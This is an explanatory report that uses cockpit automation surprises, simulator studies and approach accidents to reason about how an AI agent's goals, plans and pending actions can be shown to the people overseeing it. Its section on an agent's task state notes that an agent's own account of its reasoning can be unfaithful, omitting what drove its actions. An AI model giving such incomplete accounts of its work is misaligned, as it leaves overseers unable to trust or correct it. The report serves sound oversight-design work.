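# Cockpit Automation Surprise as Evidence on Showing an AI Agent's Internal State to Its Overseers

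## Modes, automation surprise and an agent's task state

Cockpit automation consists of the autopilots and flight computers that steer a modern airliner, hold its speed and altitude, and follow a programmed route. Pilots remain responsible for the flight, so much of their work is monitoring these systems. Since the 1980s, researchers have collected cases in which pilots misjudged what the automation was doing, often with the correct information on a display in front of them. People who oversee AI agents now have a similar job, watching a record of the steps the software takes as it works through a long task on their behalf. Both settings raise the question of whether people oversee automation better when they can see more of its internal state.

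Intuitively, the answer is yes, and official guidance has long leaned that way. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in the chapter *Automation* (2003) of its human factors design standard, asks designers to keep users informed of a system's "operating mode, intent, function, and output". The cockpit record makes the answer less obvious, as one routine manoeuvre shows.

### One climb, three modes

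A mode is a setting that determines how an automated system responds to a given input or situation. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) begins with the example of a universal remote control. A viewer presses "VCR", starts a film, gets a phone call and presses "mute". Nothing happens, because muting is a television command and the remote is still in VCR mode. The remote has no light or label showing its mode, so the viewer has to remember which mode button they pressed last.

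An autopilot's labels appear on the flight mode annunciator, or mode display, a strip that shows the active mode (the one controlling the aircraft now) and any armed mode (one that will take over automatically when some condition is met). Three pages of an autopilot manual from the avionics maker Garmin, *Vertical Speed Mode*, *Selected Altitude Capture Mode (ALTS)* (2026) and *Altitude Hold Mode (ALT)* (2026), give the steps and labels for a climb. Suppose the target is 5,000 feet.

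| Step | What the pilot commanded | What the system changed itself | What the mode display showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | Set 5,000 feet and pressed the vertical speed key | Armed altitude capture | Green "VS" with the climb rate, white "ALTS" for the armed capture |
| Capture | Nothing | Near 5,000 feet, switched from vertical speed to capture and armed altitude hold | Green "ALTS", flashing for up to ten seconds, and a white label for the armed hold |
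| Hold | Nothing | Within 50 feet of the target, switched from capture to hold | Green "ALT", flashing for ten seconds |

The switches to capture and to hold are indirect mode changes, which the automation makes without a command from the pilot at that moment. They are useful because the pilot no longer has to remember to level off, but they also mean that turning the altitude knob has different effects a few seconds apart. During the climb it only sets a new target, while during capture it also switches the Garmin autopilot to a more basic mode that holds the aircraft's nose at a fixed angle, with capture armed for the new altitude. The effect is more serious on other autopilots. According to the FAA's *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter for pilots, any change the pilot makes during this short phase usually cancels the capture and lets the aircraft fly past the selected altitude.

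*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) retells a case from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. The aircraft was an MD-88, whose mode display has one window for the active climb mode and another for the armed mode. The captain set 5,000 feet, which armed the autopilot to capture that altitude, and started a climb in vertical speed mode. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, he switched to a mode that climbs at a constant airspeed. Three seconds later the autopilot entered capture mode by itself. The active window changed to "ALT CAP" and the armed window went blank. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute. This returned the autopilot to vertical speed mode, with nothing armed to end the climb. At 5,000 feet he remarked, "Five thousand.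 Oops, it didn't arm." He intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

Capture had in fact armed. It disarmed when the capture phase began, as the designers intended, and the mode display was correct throughout. In *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, an outline named after the researcher who reported the case, the pilot checks the mode display before reaching for the wheel, and the mode changes during the reach. A brighter label would not have helped at that instant, because nobody can read a label and stop a moving hand in a tenth of a second. Advance notice that capture was about to begin, and that touching the wheel would then cancel it, might have helped. The captain also had about ten seconds afterwards to see that the armed window was blank, but he noticed the problem only as the aircraft went through 5,000 feet.

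### Error, confusion and surprise

Three terms describe what went wrong in that cockpit, and writers often confuse them. A mode error is an action that suits one mode but is taken while the system is in another. Mode confusion is a false belief about the current or upcoming mode. An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. The MD-88 captain went through all three within seconds, but each can happen alone.

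Degani once had a long spell of mode confusion while driving. On a rainy night he set the cruise control to 40 miles an hour, then pressed the gas pedal to drive at 60 as the traffic sped up. After about ten miles he had forgotten that the cruise control was still engaged, and nothing in the car displayed it. His false belief was harmless until he took an exit ramp and let the car coast. When the speed fell just below 40, the cruise control accelerated the car into a normally busy intersection, which luckily was empty.

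Mode error without confusion is more ordinary. Someone who knows that the remote is in VCR mode may still hit "mute" out of habit, and realise the slip before the television fails to respond. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, allow for this case by counting as mode error both losing track of the mode and mixing up which action belongs to which mode.

Pilots can be surprised even when they understand the automation or know which mode is active. In *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots, one pilot described what can happen when the crew programs a new approach while already flying one. The aircraft may turn back towards the point where the approach begins. The pilot fully understood why this happens but was still surprised for a fraction of a second. A failed sensor can also surprise a crew that knows which mode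 is active.

The survey puts the rate at about three surprises per pilot per year. Nine in ten did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one caused damage. How many of them a better display could prevent depends on what caused them, and the survey's evidence on causes is hard to interpret. Asked about their latest surprise, 63 per cent of the pilots named a system malfunction among the causes. The researchers took this to mean that the pilots had not understood the system, because aircraft systems rarely fail. That is plausible, but it is an inference, and it reclassifies many reported malfunctions as gaps in the pilots' knowledge.

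Rushby made the mismatch between belief and system exact enough for a computer to search for it. He wrote the autopilot's modes and a pilot's simplified picture of them as two sets of rules, then had a program try the possible orders of events. In the pilot's picture, capture stays on from the moment it arms until the aircraft reaches the target. Picture and autopilot agree as long as this holds:

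`ideal_capture = (capture_armed or pitch_mode = alt_cap)`

The left side is the pilot's belief that the climb will stop at the target. The right side is true if capture is armed or under way. When the pilot arms capture, both sides become true. Near the target, `capture_armed` becomes false, but the pitch mode is now `alt_cap`, so the two sides still agree. If the pilot then selects vertical speed, the right side becomes false while the left stays true, and the aircraft climbs without limit. Rushby cautions that his rules may not match the real MD-88 autopilot in detail, but they locate the problem quite precisely. The pilot's mental model has no separate capture phase, and on most flights doesn't need one, so the label "ALT CAP" gives such a pilot little warning.

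### What the overseer has to do

Sarter and Woods describe the pilot's role as changing from direct control to supervisory control, in which a person sets targets and monitors while automation moves the controls. The FAA's guidance to airlines, *AC 120-123* (2022), describes monitoring as comparing the actual flightpath with the expected one, which requires a pilot to know the aircraft well enough to know what to expect. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983, as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) recounts, that supervisors without skill would not know what they were looking at and would be useless if they had to take over. A display cannot supply that skill. Researchers measure how well someone supervises by planting a fault or an unexpected event and recording whether, and how fast, the person notices and steps in.

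Researchers in this area also often measure situation awareness and workload. Situation awareness is a person's perception of what is happening, understanding of what it means, and projection of what comes next. Experimenters commonly measure it by freezing a simulation, blanking the screens and asking the person about the situation. Workload is the mental effort a task demands, which they estimate from the person's own ratings, performance on an added task, or bodily signals such as heart rate. A new display can easily improve situation awareness while raising workload. The timing of the extra effort also matters. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, argue that the burden of dealing with automation tends to concentrate in the busiest and most abnormal moments, when the crew has the least capacity to handle it.

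Woods and Sarter also distinguish data availability from observability. Data are available if they exist somewhere in the cockpit, while observability concerns how much mental work a person needs to get meaning out of them. Their demanding test for observability is whether the displays help people notice more than they were specifically looking for. The blank window on the MD-88 was available data, but it did little to answer the pilots' familiar question, "what is it doing now?", for a captain who had no reason to ask it.

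### An agent's task state

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal by choosing an action, carrying it out with software tools, reading the result and choosing again. Its task state is what it is currently set to do: its goal, plan, current step, assumptions, uncertainty and pending actions. For example, an agent removing duplicate customers from a company's database might plan to match records by email address, merge each pair and delete the leftovers. This plan assumes that each address belongs to one customer, which is false for couples who share an email account. An overseer who sees only a progress bar cannot catch this mistake before the agent deletes the records.

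The parallel with the climb is fairly close, since 5,000 feet was the goal there and the armed capture was a pending action. But the autopilot's labels come straight from the settings that control the aircraft. Most of an agent's task state has no such setting to display, so designers have to draw on other sources.

The software around the model can keep a log of the agent's actions, including the commands it ran, the files it changed and the messages it sent. If the agent cannot edit the log, it is good evidence of what happened. But it doesn't include the agent's reasons, and it is little help in predicting what the agent will do next.

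The agent's own account, which is text the model generates about its work, fills that gap. It can be reasoning before an action, a to-do list or a closing summary, and it can cover goals and assumptions in plain language. Its weakness is faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what drives the agent's behaviour. Reasoning text can omit things that influenced the result. The trace, which is the record an agent product shows its user, often mixes the log, the account and screenshots, so a reader can easily mistake the model's description of a step for proof that the step took place.

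Designers can also monitor the neural network's internal activity, usually with a probe, a small classifier that estimates from that activity whether some concept or state is present. A probe does not rely on the agent's description of itself, but its estimates can be wrong, and it covers only the concepts someone built it to detect.

### Forms of display

An overseer can get the same information from a continuous display, a display on request, or a flag. A continuous display, such as the strip of mode labels, is always visible, but the overseer has to look at it at the right time. A display on request, such as a log that the user has to unfold, takes no attention until someone opens it, but they need a reason to open it. A flag draws attention to one state or event, so the overseer has less to notice, but the designer has to decide in advance what to flag. Real displays combine these forms.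 For example, the Garmin mode label is shown continuously, and its ten seconds of flashing are a flag.

Regulators required altitude alerts on commercial jets in the early 1970s, after a growing number of crews had strayed from their assigned altitude. According to the FAA handbook, the alerts helped reduce these deviations, but some pilots stopped monitoring altitude and just listened for the chime, so nothing was left to catch the mistake if they missed it. Woods and Sarter point out that simple alarms often come too early or too late. They say a sound for every automatic trim adjustment would probably tell pilots too much, when what they need to know is that the automation is nearing the limit of what it can correct. They don't think designers can solve this by adding an indication for each known problem, because the indications would compete for the same attention.

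The word "transparency" also confuses arguments about how much to show, because it has two opposite meanings. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report on nuclear plants, distinguish seeing-into transparency, which makes the automation's goals, activity and reasoning visible to the operator, from seeing-through transparency, which lets the automation work unnoticed so that the operator sees only the task. Their example of seeing-through design done well is electronic stability control in cars, which corrects a skid silently, and they see little reason to show drivers its workings. The FAA's handbook uses the word in the seeing-through sense when it calls an automated approach procedure "transparent to the pilot".

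Drivers do not have to supervise stability control, however. An overseer has to be ready to step in, so a pure seeing-through design is hard to defend for any system that may need a person's help. At the other extreme, Skraaning and colleagues expect that a radical seeing-into design for advanced automation would almost certainly overload its operators. For learned systems that even their designers may not fully understand, they suggest a middle course called attainable comprehension, in which operators get a simplified rationale for the system's decisions. As of 2020, they had not found a design method made for it. The approach also depends heavily on the rationale being faithful, because a simplified rationale can be easy to follow and still be wrong.

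## The first simulator studies of pilots and flight management computers

To find out whether trouble like the MD-88 captain's was common or came from one pilot's bad luck or inattention, researchers began by asking pilots. For *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, Wiener (1989) spent three years studying crews at two US airlines who flew the Boeing 757, an early "glass cockpit" airliner, in which computer screens replaced many of the dials. The pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, their errors and their ability to manage the flight. Wiener's short summary of this work, *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, describes less physical work but more planning, choosing and monitoring, and an overall workload that could go up or down.

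Wiener also asked the pilots to rate statements about the automation. According to Sarter and Woods, about 55 per cent of those with more than a year on the 757 agreed that the automation still surprised them, and about 20 per cent agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Wiener condensed the pilots' complaints into three questions, which asked what the automation was doing at the moment, the reason for its last action, and what to expect from it next.

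### What surprised the pilots

Sarter and Woods sent the same two statements to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline. They also asked the pilots to describe actual incidents, because ratings can't show what the surprises were. Of the 135 who replied, about two thirds said the automation still surprised them, and about 45 per cent said there were modes and features they did not understand. The incidents are more useful than these percentages, which are poor estimates for the whole airline because only 15 per cent of the pilots replied, and those with an incident to report were probably more likely to do so.

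Most of them involved the flight management system, the computer that flies a programmed route. Pilots can use knobs and buttons on a panel to set an immediate target, such as a new altitude, or type data for the whole flight into a keyboard unit whose small screen shows one page at a time. In vertical navigation mode, the computer uses the typed data to calculate a climb or descent path and then follows it.

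The largest group of reports concerned vertical navigation. In 25 of them, pilots said they could not picture the path the computer had calculated, so they could not always anticipate or understand what it did to stay on that path. In nine more, the aircraft did not start down at the point where it should have. One crew had entered a cruise altitude of 31,000 feet and never changed it after a controller told them to level off at 29,000. At the displayed start of descent, although everything appeared to be engaged, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190 while the pilots worked out why. When they finally started the descent, the computer put the aircraft into a descent of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

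This surprise came from an input that had been harmless when the pilots made it. Nine reports described similar trouble with data that did not carry over from one page to another. For example, a pilot might enter a lower speed on the cruise page, unaware that the descent page kept the old, higher one. The aircraft would then speed up at the start of the descent, when the pilot expected it to slow down.

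Another 28 reports concerned indirect mode changes. The most common involved vertical speed mode, in which the aircraft climbs or descends at a rate the pilot chooses. If that rate pushes the airspeed out of its permitted range, the system switches to a different mode to correct it, and the climb or descent rate can change greatly. Another 14 reports concerned rarely used modes, though the pilots did not consider them critical.

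In 54 of the reports in the collection, the system rejected what the pilot typed, often because the airline was running three slightly different versions of the software, each with its own required format. These are ordinary usability problems that a better display of the active mode would not have fixed.

Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews in 15 simulator sessions as they trained for the 737-300. The crews learned the basic procedures quickly, but in the later sessions they still had trouble with novel situations. Some could describe what the automatic throttle does during a normal takeoff but could not work out what this meant for an aborted one. Psychologists call this inert knowledge, meaning knowledge that a person can recite but does not apply when it is needed.

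### The simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco

For their main experiment, Sarter and Woods designed a 60-minute flight around the problems they had collected. Twenty airline pilots flew it one at a time on a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had line experience on the aircraft, with an average of about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits, and six were finishing their training. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control, while an observer introduced failures and recorded what the pilots did. In quiet moments, the researchers also asked each pilot what the automation would do next, or what the pilot would do in a hypothetical event.

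Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with routine tasks, such as changing the route or building a holding pattern. The results below come from less routine tasks.

| Situation | What the pilot needed to know or do | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots | Disconnect the automatic throttle, or it will push the power up again | Question | 16 of 20 left this out |
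| Mode labels during takeoff | "N1" appears first, then "THR HOLD" | Question | 15 of 20 did not predict both |
| Go-around mode, for breaking off a landing | It becomes available below 2,000 feet | Question | 15 of 20 did not know the altitude |
| Leaving approach mode late in the descent | Only three methods work | Question | 7 of 20 knew none, and 7 more mixed working methods with useless ones |
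| Too steep a climb in vertical speed mode | The system changes mode to protect the airspeed | Question | 11 of 20 did not know |
| Starting an automatic approach | Lower the target altitude first, or the aircraft stays level | Flown | 8 of 20 did not lower it |

The abandoned takeoff shows how an indirect mode change can surprise a pilot. Below 64 knots the automatic throttle drives the engines to takeoff power, so if the pilot pulls the levers back, the system moves them forward again. At 64 knots it changes mode, after which the levers stay where the pilot puts them. Only four of the 20 pilots mentioned disconnecting the automatic throttle without being prompted, and one of those four thought it was just standard procedure. When the researchers asked the other 16 about it directly, three realised what they had missed.

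Leaving approach mode was also hard because, on this aircraft, selecting a different mode does not release the approach once the autopilot has locked on to both of the runway's guidance beams. Six pilots thought that pressing the approach button again would work, and five would have tried selecting another vertical mode. When a controller has just told a pilot to turn away from other traffic, the pilot has no time to try these one by one.

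Experience helped with only some of this. All six trainees failed the question about the steep climb, compared with five of the 14 experienced pilots. Trainees were also much more likely to enter a new target and forget to activate the mode that would use it. But five of the eight pilots who began the approach without lowering the target altitude were experienced, and the result surprised them as well. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can fly for years using a few familiar modes, which gives them little reason to discover such gaps.

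Most of the table comes from questions, so it measures what pilots know about the automation more than what they notice on a display. The most direct evidence on noticing came when the observer switched off the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The glideslope marker and the steering bars disappeared from the main flight display. Although the pilots were looking straight at this display, some took several minutes to realise that anything was wrong. Sarter and Woods did not time them precisely. They concluded that making something disappear is a poor way to signal a fault, which is also a fair description of the blank window in the MD-88. When they asked what losing the beam would do, 54 per cent of pilots answered correctly for the altitude at which it failed, and 15 per cent for a failure below 1,500 feet. (These percentages fit a group of about 13 pilots,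 so some of the 20 probably did not get this event.)

The earlier problems might have been specific to Boeing's early glass cockpits, so Sarter and Woods next studied the Airbus A320, a newer aircraft whose automation has more autonomy and authority. *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Sarter and Woods, 2000) reports a full-mission simulation in which mode errors and automation surprises still occurred. The A320 also seemed to create more situations in which pilots could step in late or not at all when the automation did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods suggest this may be because its systems are more autonomous and more closely linked.

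If that is right, a display for more autonomous automation needs to prompt the pilot to check what the automation is doing. The MD-88 captain made his mistake by turning a wheel, and that action might have prompted him to check the result. A pilot who fails to step in may have done nothing for several minutes that would prompt a check.

### Explaining surprises after the fact

Years later, *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, by Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, tested whether pilots could explain such events without time pressure. The researchers gave each of 202 airline pilots a questionnaire describing three of five scenarios in which automation behaved unexpectedly, and asked why it had happened. They could use 178 of the questionnaires. They counted an answer as acceptable if it named an accurate cause, even if it didn't explain how that cause produced the behaviour.

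The easiest scenario involved the localizer, the radio beam that lines an aircraft up with the runway. After a sharp turn, the aircraft flew straight through the beam and tried to rejoin it from the other side. 83 per cent of pilots gave only acceptable explanations. The aircraft had arrived too fast and at too steep an angle, which could also make someone flying by hand overshoot.

About half the pilots managed the next two. In one, the pilot commanded a turn just after takeoff, but the aircraft kept flying straight because the autopilot does not turn until it reaches a certain altitude. In the other, the pilot selected a lower altitude just as the autopilot began to capture the old one, and the aircraft kept climbing. This is similar to what happened to the MD-88 captain. Half of these pilots could not explain it even with the sequence written out.

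Two scenarios depended on the inner workings of the flight management computer. In the first, the crew correctly entered a new runway but the aircraft ignored the new approach. Changing the runway can leave a gap in the programmed route, and the computer may then simply hold its last heading. Only 29 per cent explained this acceptably. In the second, a correctly programmed descent missed its altitude limits, and 21 per cent could say why. (The abstract gives the overall range as 19 to 86 per cent, but those figures match the numbers of pilots in the results, not the percentages.)

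Mauro and colleagues found no link between pilots' scores and their flight hours, experience with automation or source of training. They concluded that pilots understand automation less as it becomes more complex. The order of the scenarios by difficulty fits that conclusion, but the two hardest also relied on data and calculations hidden from the pilot, so the study can't separate the effect of complexity from that of poor visibility.

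### Weak feedback

Norman (1989), a cognitive scientist, argues in *The "Problem" of Automation* that the real problem is missing feedback, rather than the "overautomation" that critics at the time blamed for taking pilots out of the control loop. The last of his three case studies is a crew's report from 1987. At 35,000 feet, the flight engineer of a three-engine jet noticed that one fuel tank was emptying although all the engines were drawing from another. Fuel was pouring out of a wing. The aircraft had become about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been quietly correcting for this by holding the control wheel to one side. The captain noticed the wheel only after the engineer spoke up.

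Norman then asks what would have happened if the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. To the captain, the flying would be just as automatic, but a human colleague would probably remark that the aircraft needed more and more correction, and wonder why. On this view, the problem was that the autopilot worked silently. Designers understandably leave such remarks out because the automation works without them.

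The case also shows why available data may not be observable. The wheel turned in front of the pilots, so they technically had the information. Norman later took part in an informal re-creation of the incident in a NASA simulator, where the flight engineer again missed the wheel's position, even though he had read the report of the original event.

Other information is available only in pieces. On the 737-300, the altitude set on the panel overrides the descent typed into the computer. A pilot can look up both values but has to know which one takes precedence. Sarter and Woods argue that finding, combining and interpreting such data is itself demanding, particularly when the crew is busy. Woods and Sarter describe how reviewers who know the outcome of an accident can overlook this effort, remarking that all the necessary data was there and asking why nobody put it together.

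Norman warns against adding alarms, because a cockpit full of them irritates pilots as much as it informs them. He wants feedback that is more like the conversation of a good crew, but admits that nobody knew how to build it. A program that reports an unusual fuel imbalance would be easy to write, but the next problem will involve a different system and a slightly different anomaly. Norman makes a good case for feedback but doesn't specify a display.

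### Faulty understanding

The other explanation emphasizes what pilots know. Mauro and colleagues doubt that designers can make the automation much simpler, because it has to handle a complicated environment with little help. They want pilots to be taught what each mode controls, what data it uses, what targets it pursues, and what it does when it reaches or misses them. A pilot who lacks this knowledge learns little from an accurate label. A trained pilot who sees "THR HOLD" knows that the throttle levers will now stay where they are, but many of the pilots in the 1993 experiment would have understood much less from it.

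These explanations are compatible, and several researchers hold both. Mauro's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* treats inadequate mental models and inadequate information about the automation's state as separate causes that need different remedies. Woods and Sarter argue that surprise is most likely when automation acts without an immediate command, the user's understanding has gaps, and feedback is weak. Sarter and Woods add that poor feedback can produce poor understanding. Pilots learn how a system works partly by seeing how it responds to their actions, so a cockpit that doesn't show why the automation acts as it does gives them few chances to correct a mistaken belief.

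This makes it hard to separate the effects of poor displays from those of gaps in pilots' knowledge. When 16 of 20 pilots omit a step in answer to a question, the immediate cause is a gap in knowledge, and no display could have helped them answer. But years of better feedback might have closed that gap. A display can also reduce how much pilots have to work out from memory. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, studied 234 incident reports from US airline crews and found that in many cases the automation had done exactly what the crew had programmed, but the crew believed they had programmed something else. They recommend displays that predict the flight path, along with better training and simpler instructions from air traffic control. Such displays may help pilots who could not have worked out from the modes where the aircraft was about to go.

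### Counting surprises

Sarter and Woods designed their simulator flight to provoke known problems, so 16 out of 20 is an estimate of how many pilots had a particular gap in their knowledge. It doesn't measure how often the gap causes trouble. De Boer and Hurts's *Automation surprise* used the survey of Dutch pilots described earlier to get figures from routine flying.

*Models of Automation Surprise* uses the same survey to criticise researchers who define the problem as complacency, in which pilots trust the automation too much, stop checking it and lose awareness of the situation. These researchers judge pilots against an ideal of how they should have divided their attention. Robert de Boer and Sidney Dekker argue that terms like "complacency" blame the operator without explaining anything. Their own definition, in which the crew discovers the mismatch only when it notices something strange,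 closely follows Woods and Sarter, so their criticism does not apply to researchers who blame weak feedback.

The survey data fit the researchers' view in some respects. They reasoned that if surprises came from excessive trust, a surprise should reduce that trust sharply, but 59 per cent of the 180 pilots who described one said their trust had not changed. They also expected complacent pilots to depend on an alarm or a colleague to point out the problem, but 89 per cent said they had noticed it themselves.

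The figures on causes are less convincing. The survey reports that pilots named overtrust or complacency in 38 cases, or 12 per cent, but this is a share of all 315 causes named, since pilots could choose several. The 63 per cent figure for malfunctions is a share of the 180 surprises, and on that basis overtrust or complacency was named in 21 per cent. The figure for lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems is 19 per cent. If that is also a share of the 180 surprises, pilots blamed overtrust slightly more often than lack of knowledge, which would weaken an argument that lack of knowledge is the main cause.

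Trippe and Mauro's analysis of incident reports gives some outside support to the decision to treat most reported malfunctions as misunderstandings. They could identify what triggered the surprise in 213 reports. Pilots' own actions triggered it in 66 per cent of these, and the automation or another aircraft system did in 24 per cent. About half of the pilots' actions were attempts to follow a controller's instruction. However, the comparison is rough because crews file incident reports for different reasons than they answer surveys, and the reports seldom had enough detail to confirm a malfunction.

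Someone who blames weak feedback can also reply that the survey counts only the mismatches that pilots noticed. It asked about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", so a pilot who misread a mode without consequence, or never learned of the mistake, had nothing to report. This makes it less impressive that 89 per cent discovered the surprise themselves. No pilot in the survey credited air traffic control with the discovery, but in the incident reports controllers spotted the problem before or at the same time as the crew in 20 per cent of cases. When aircraft strayed off course, controllers noticed first in 63 per cent of cases.

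Woods and Sarter found that crews usually discover their misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour, for instance when it flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off. A crew noticing a problem itself therefore does not show that the display worked. In 64 per cent of Trippe and Mauro's reports, the aircraft's speed or position had already changed substantially before the crew noticed. Crews usually have time to recover at cruising altitude but may not close to the ground, and 55 per cent of the surprises in those reports came during arrival and approach.

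## Four accidents in which the cockpit displayed the mode

A crew that misjudges the automation close to the ground may have less than a minute to notice the mistake. Between 1992 and 2013, four airliners crashed on approach after their crews misjudged the automation. As far as investigators could tell, each cockpit displayed the active mode, whereas pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX later faced a function that their manuals left out. The four crews made different kinds of mistakes, so a better display would probably have helped some more than others.

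### Strasbourg, 1992

Air Inter 148, an Airbus A320 with 96 people aboard, was approaching Strasbourg at night with no visibility. The captain had briefed a descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet a minute at the aircraft's speed. The aircraft instead descended at 3,300 feet a minute and hit a mountain about 45 seconds later, killing 87 people.

The A320's autopilot accepts a descent command as either a vertical speed in feet per minute or a flight path angle in degrees. The two modes used the same knob and display window, and pushing the knob switched between them. The FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, an entry in its library of accidents, explains that the window left off the last two digits of a vertical speed, so a descent of 3,300 feet a minute appeared as "-33", while an angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3". A captain who forgot to switch to flight path angle mode and then dialled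 in the briefed angle would have got about four times the descent rate he wanted. The only signs of the error would have been the missing decimal point and a small label nearby naming the active mode.

This account is the investigators' unproven hypothesis. The French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) lists among its established facts that the autopilot was "almost certainly" using heading and vertical speed, and that its setting had not changed since the final turn. This is consistent with the captain using heading mode to follow the controller's turns and never switching modes for the descent. But in its chapter on direct causes, the Commission calls a mix-up of modes, or a mistake in setting the number, only "quite probable". It considered a fault in the control panel "very improbable" but could not exclude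 one.

Whatever started the descent, the crew had other signs that it was wrong, including a low nose and rising speed. The Commission thought they missed these because a late change of plan had suddenly increased their workload, and most of that work went into lining up with the runway. They also skipped many required callouts and cross-checks. Neither pilot knew the A320 well, as the captain had 162 hours on it and the co-pilot 61. The captain remarked that they needed to watch the descent about 30 seconds after it began, 15 seconds before the crash.

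The Commission also criticised the displays. Its recommendations on the cockpit interface describe mode labels as small text that pilots have to look at directly and then decode, so a crew glancing at them could misunderstand what the automation was doing. Airlines taught pilots to enter a command on the control panel and check it on the main flight display, and the Commission asked for the main flight display to show the target rate or angle too. It also noted that the navigation screen mapped the aircraft's horizontal position but gave no equivalent picture of its height above the terrain. Later A320 panels show all the digits, so the same setting appears as "-3300".

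A ground proximity warning might have saved the flight whichever hypothesis is right, because it responds to the terrain whether or not anyone understands the mode. Air Inter had left the system off its aircraft after trials in the 1970s produced many false alarms, and had not yet begun fitting an improved version to its A320s. After the FAA required the warning in the United States, crashes of this type fell, by the agency's count, from an average of 2.8 a year to no more than two in any year.

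### Nagoya, 1994

The captain of China Airlines 140, an Airbus A300-600R, knew which mode was active and said so several times. His first officer was flying the approach to Nagoya by hand when he accidentally triggered the go lever, which sits just below the knob of the thrust lever. This engaged go-around mode, in which the aircraft adds power and climbs away from the runway, but the crew still wanted to land. The Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) uses the flight recorders to reconstruct what followed.

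| Seconds after the lever | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 | The captain told the first officer that he had triggered the go lever, and then to "disengage it" |
| 13 | One of the pilots engaged both autopilots, which also went into go-around mode |
| 25 | The captain warned that the aircraft was in go-around mode |
| About 31 | The autopilots had moved the horizontal stabiliser almost to its nose-up limit |
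| 40 | The captain repeated his warning |
| 44 | The first officer disconnected the autopilots |
| 52 | A system that protects against stalling added power, which pushed the nose up |
| 58 | The captain took control |
| 66 | He gave up the landing and applied full power |
| 100 | The aircraft hit the ground, killing 264 of the 271 people aboard |

Throughout this time the first officer was pushing the control wheel forward to return to the normal path. The wheel moves the elevators, which are hinged surfaces on the back of the stabiliser. The autopilots were tilting the whole stabiliser, a much larger surface, the other way. For a while the two roughly cancelled out, and the aircraft began to descend as the crew wanted. But the stabiliser stayed near its limit after the autopilots disconnected. When the captain applied full power, the nose rose to more than 52 degrees and the aircraft stalled.

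The mode display showed "GO AROUND", and the captain evidently read it. His recorded words contradict the aviation journalist David Learmount, who wrote that the crew's actions suggested they had not realised the mode was on. The crew apparently didn't know how to get out of the mode. The Commission infers that the first officer pressed only the landing mode button, which cannot cancel a go-around on this aircraft. He first had to select another horizontal mode and another vertical one. Sarter and Woods had found the same kind of gap in knowledge among 737-300 pilots, several of whom expected to leave approach mode by pressing its button again.

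The investigators could not determine why the captain kept telling the first officer to push. He may not have known that the autopilots were on, or he may have thought that the first officer had already cancelled the go-around. He may also have believed, from his experience on the Boeing 747, that a pilot could overpower the autopilot. That belief would usually have been reasonable, since, according to Learmount, force on the control column disconnected the A300's autopilot in every mode except go-around. European regulators had required the exception so that pilots could not disturb an automatic go-around close to the ground, and they dropped it in March 1996 because of this accident.

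The crew's misunderstanding of the stabiliser lasted longer than any confusion about the mode. The stabiliser began to move 13 seconds after the lever was triggered, and the captain still seemed unaware of its position when he took control 45 seconds later. The Commission criticised the lack of a proper alert for this movement and a manual that pilots found hard to understand. The captain already knew the mode, so a clearer label would have given him no new information. He needed to know that the autopilot was working against his first officer, much as the captain in Norman's fuel leak case needed to know that the autopilot was holding the wheel to one side.

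### Amsterdam, 2009

On Turkish Airlines 1951, a Boeing 737-800, the mode display showed the same label for two modes with very different consequences. Air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards Amsterdam's runway when it was close to the runway and above the normal approach path, so the crew selected vertical speed mode to descend to the path. Descending and slowing down at the same time required idle power. The automatic throttle reduced power to idle, and the display showed its mode as "RETARD".

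Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, a study for the Dutch Safety Board, explains that that label could refer to either of two modes. "Retard descent" reduces power for a planned descent and is normally followed by another mode that protects the chosen speed. "Retard flare" is for the last moments of an automatic landing, and it keeps the engines at idle without maintaining any speed. The aircraft was in retard flare at about 2,000 feet because its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, was faulty. The altimeter gave a height of minus 8 feet, according to the Dutch Safety Board (2010).

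The mismatch lasted about 100 seconds, but for the first 70 the aircraft did what the crew wanted. It then slowed to the selected landing speed, where the throttle should have added power. For the next 30 seconds the speed kept falling while the crew finished the landing checklist and the autopilot raised the nose to stay on the approach path. A vibrating control column then warned the crew that the aircraft was about to stall, but it was too late to recover, and nine people died.

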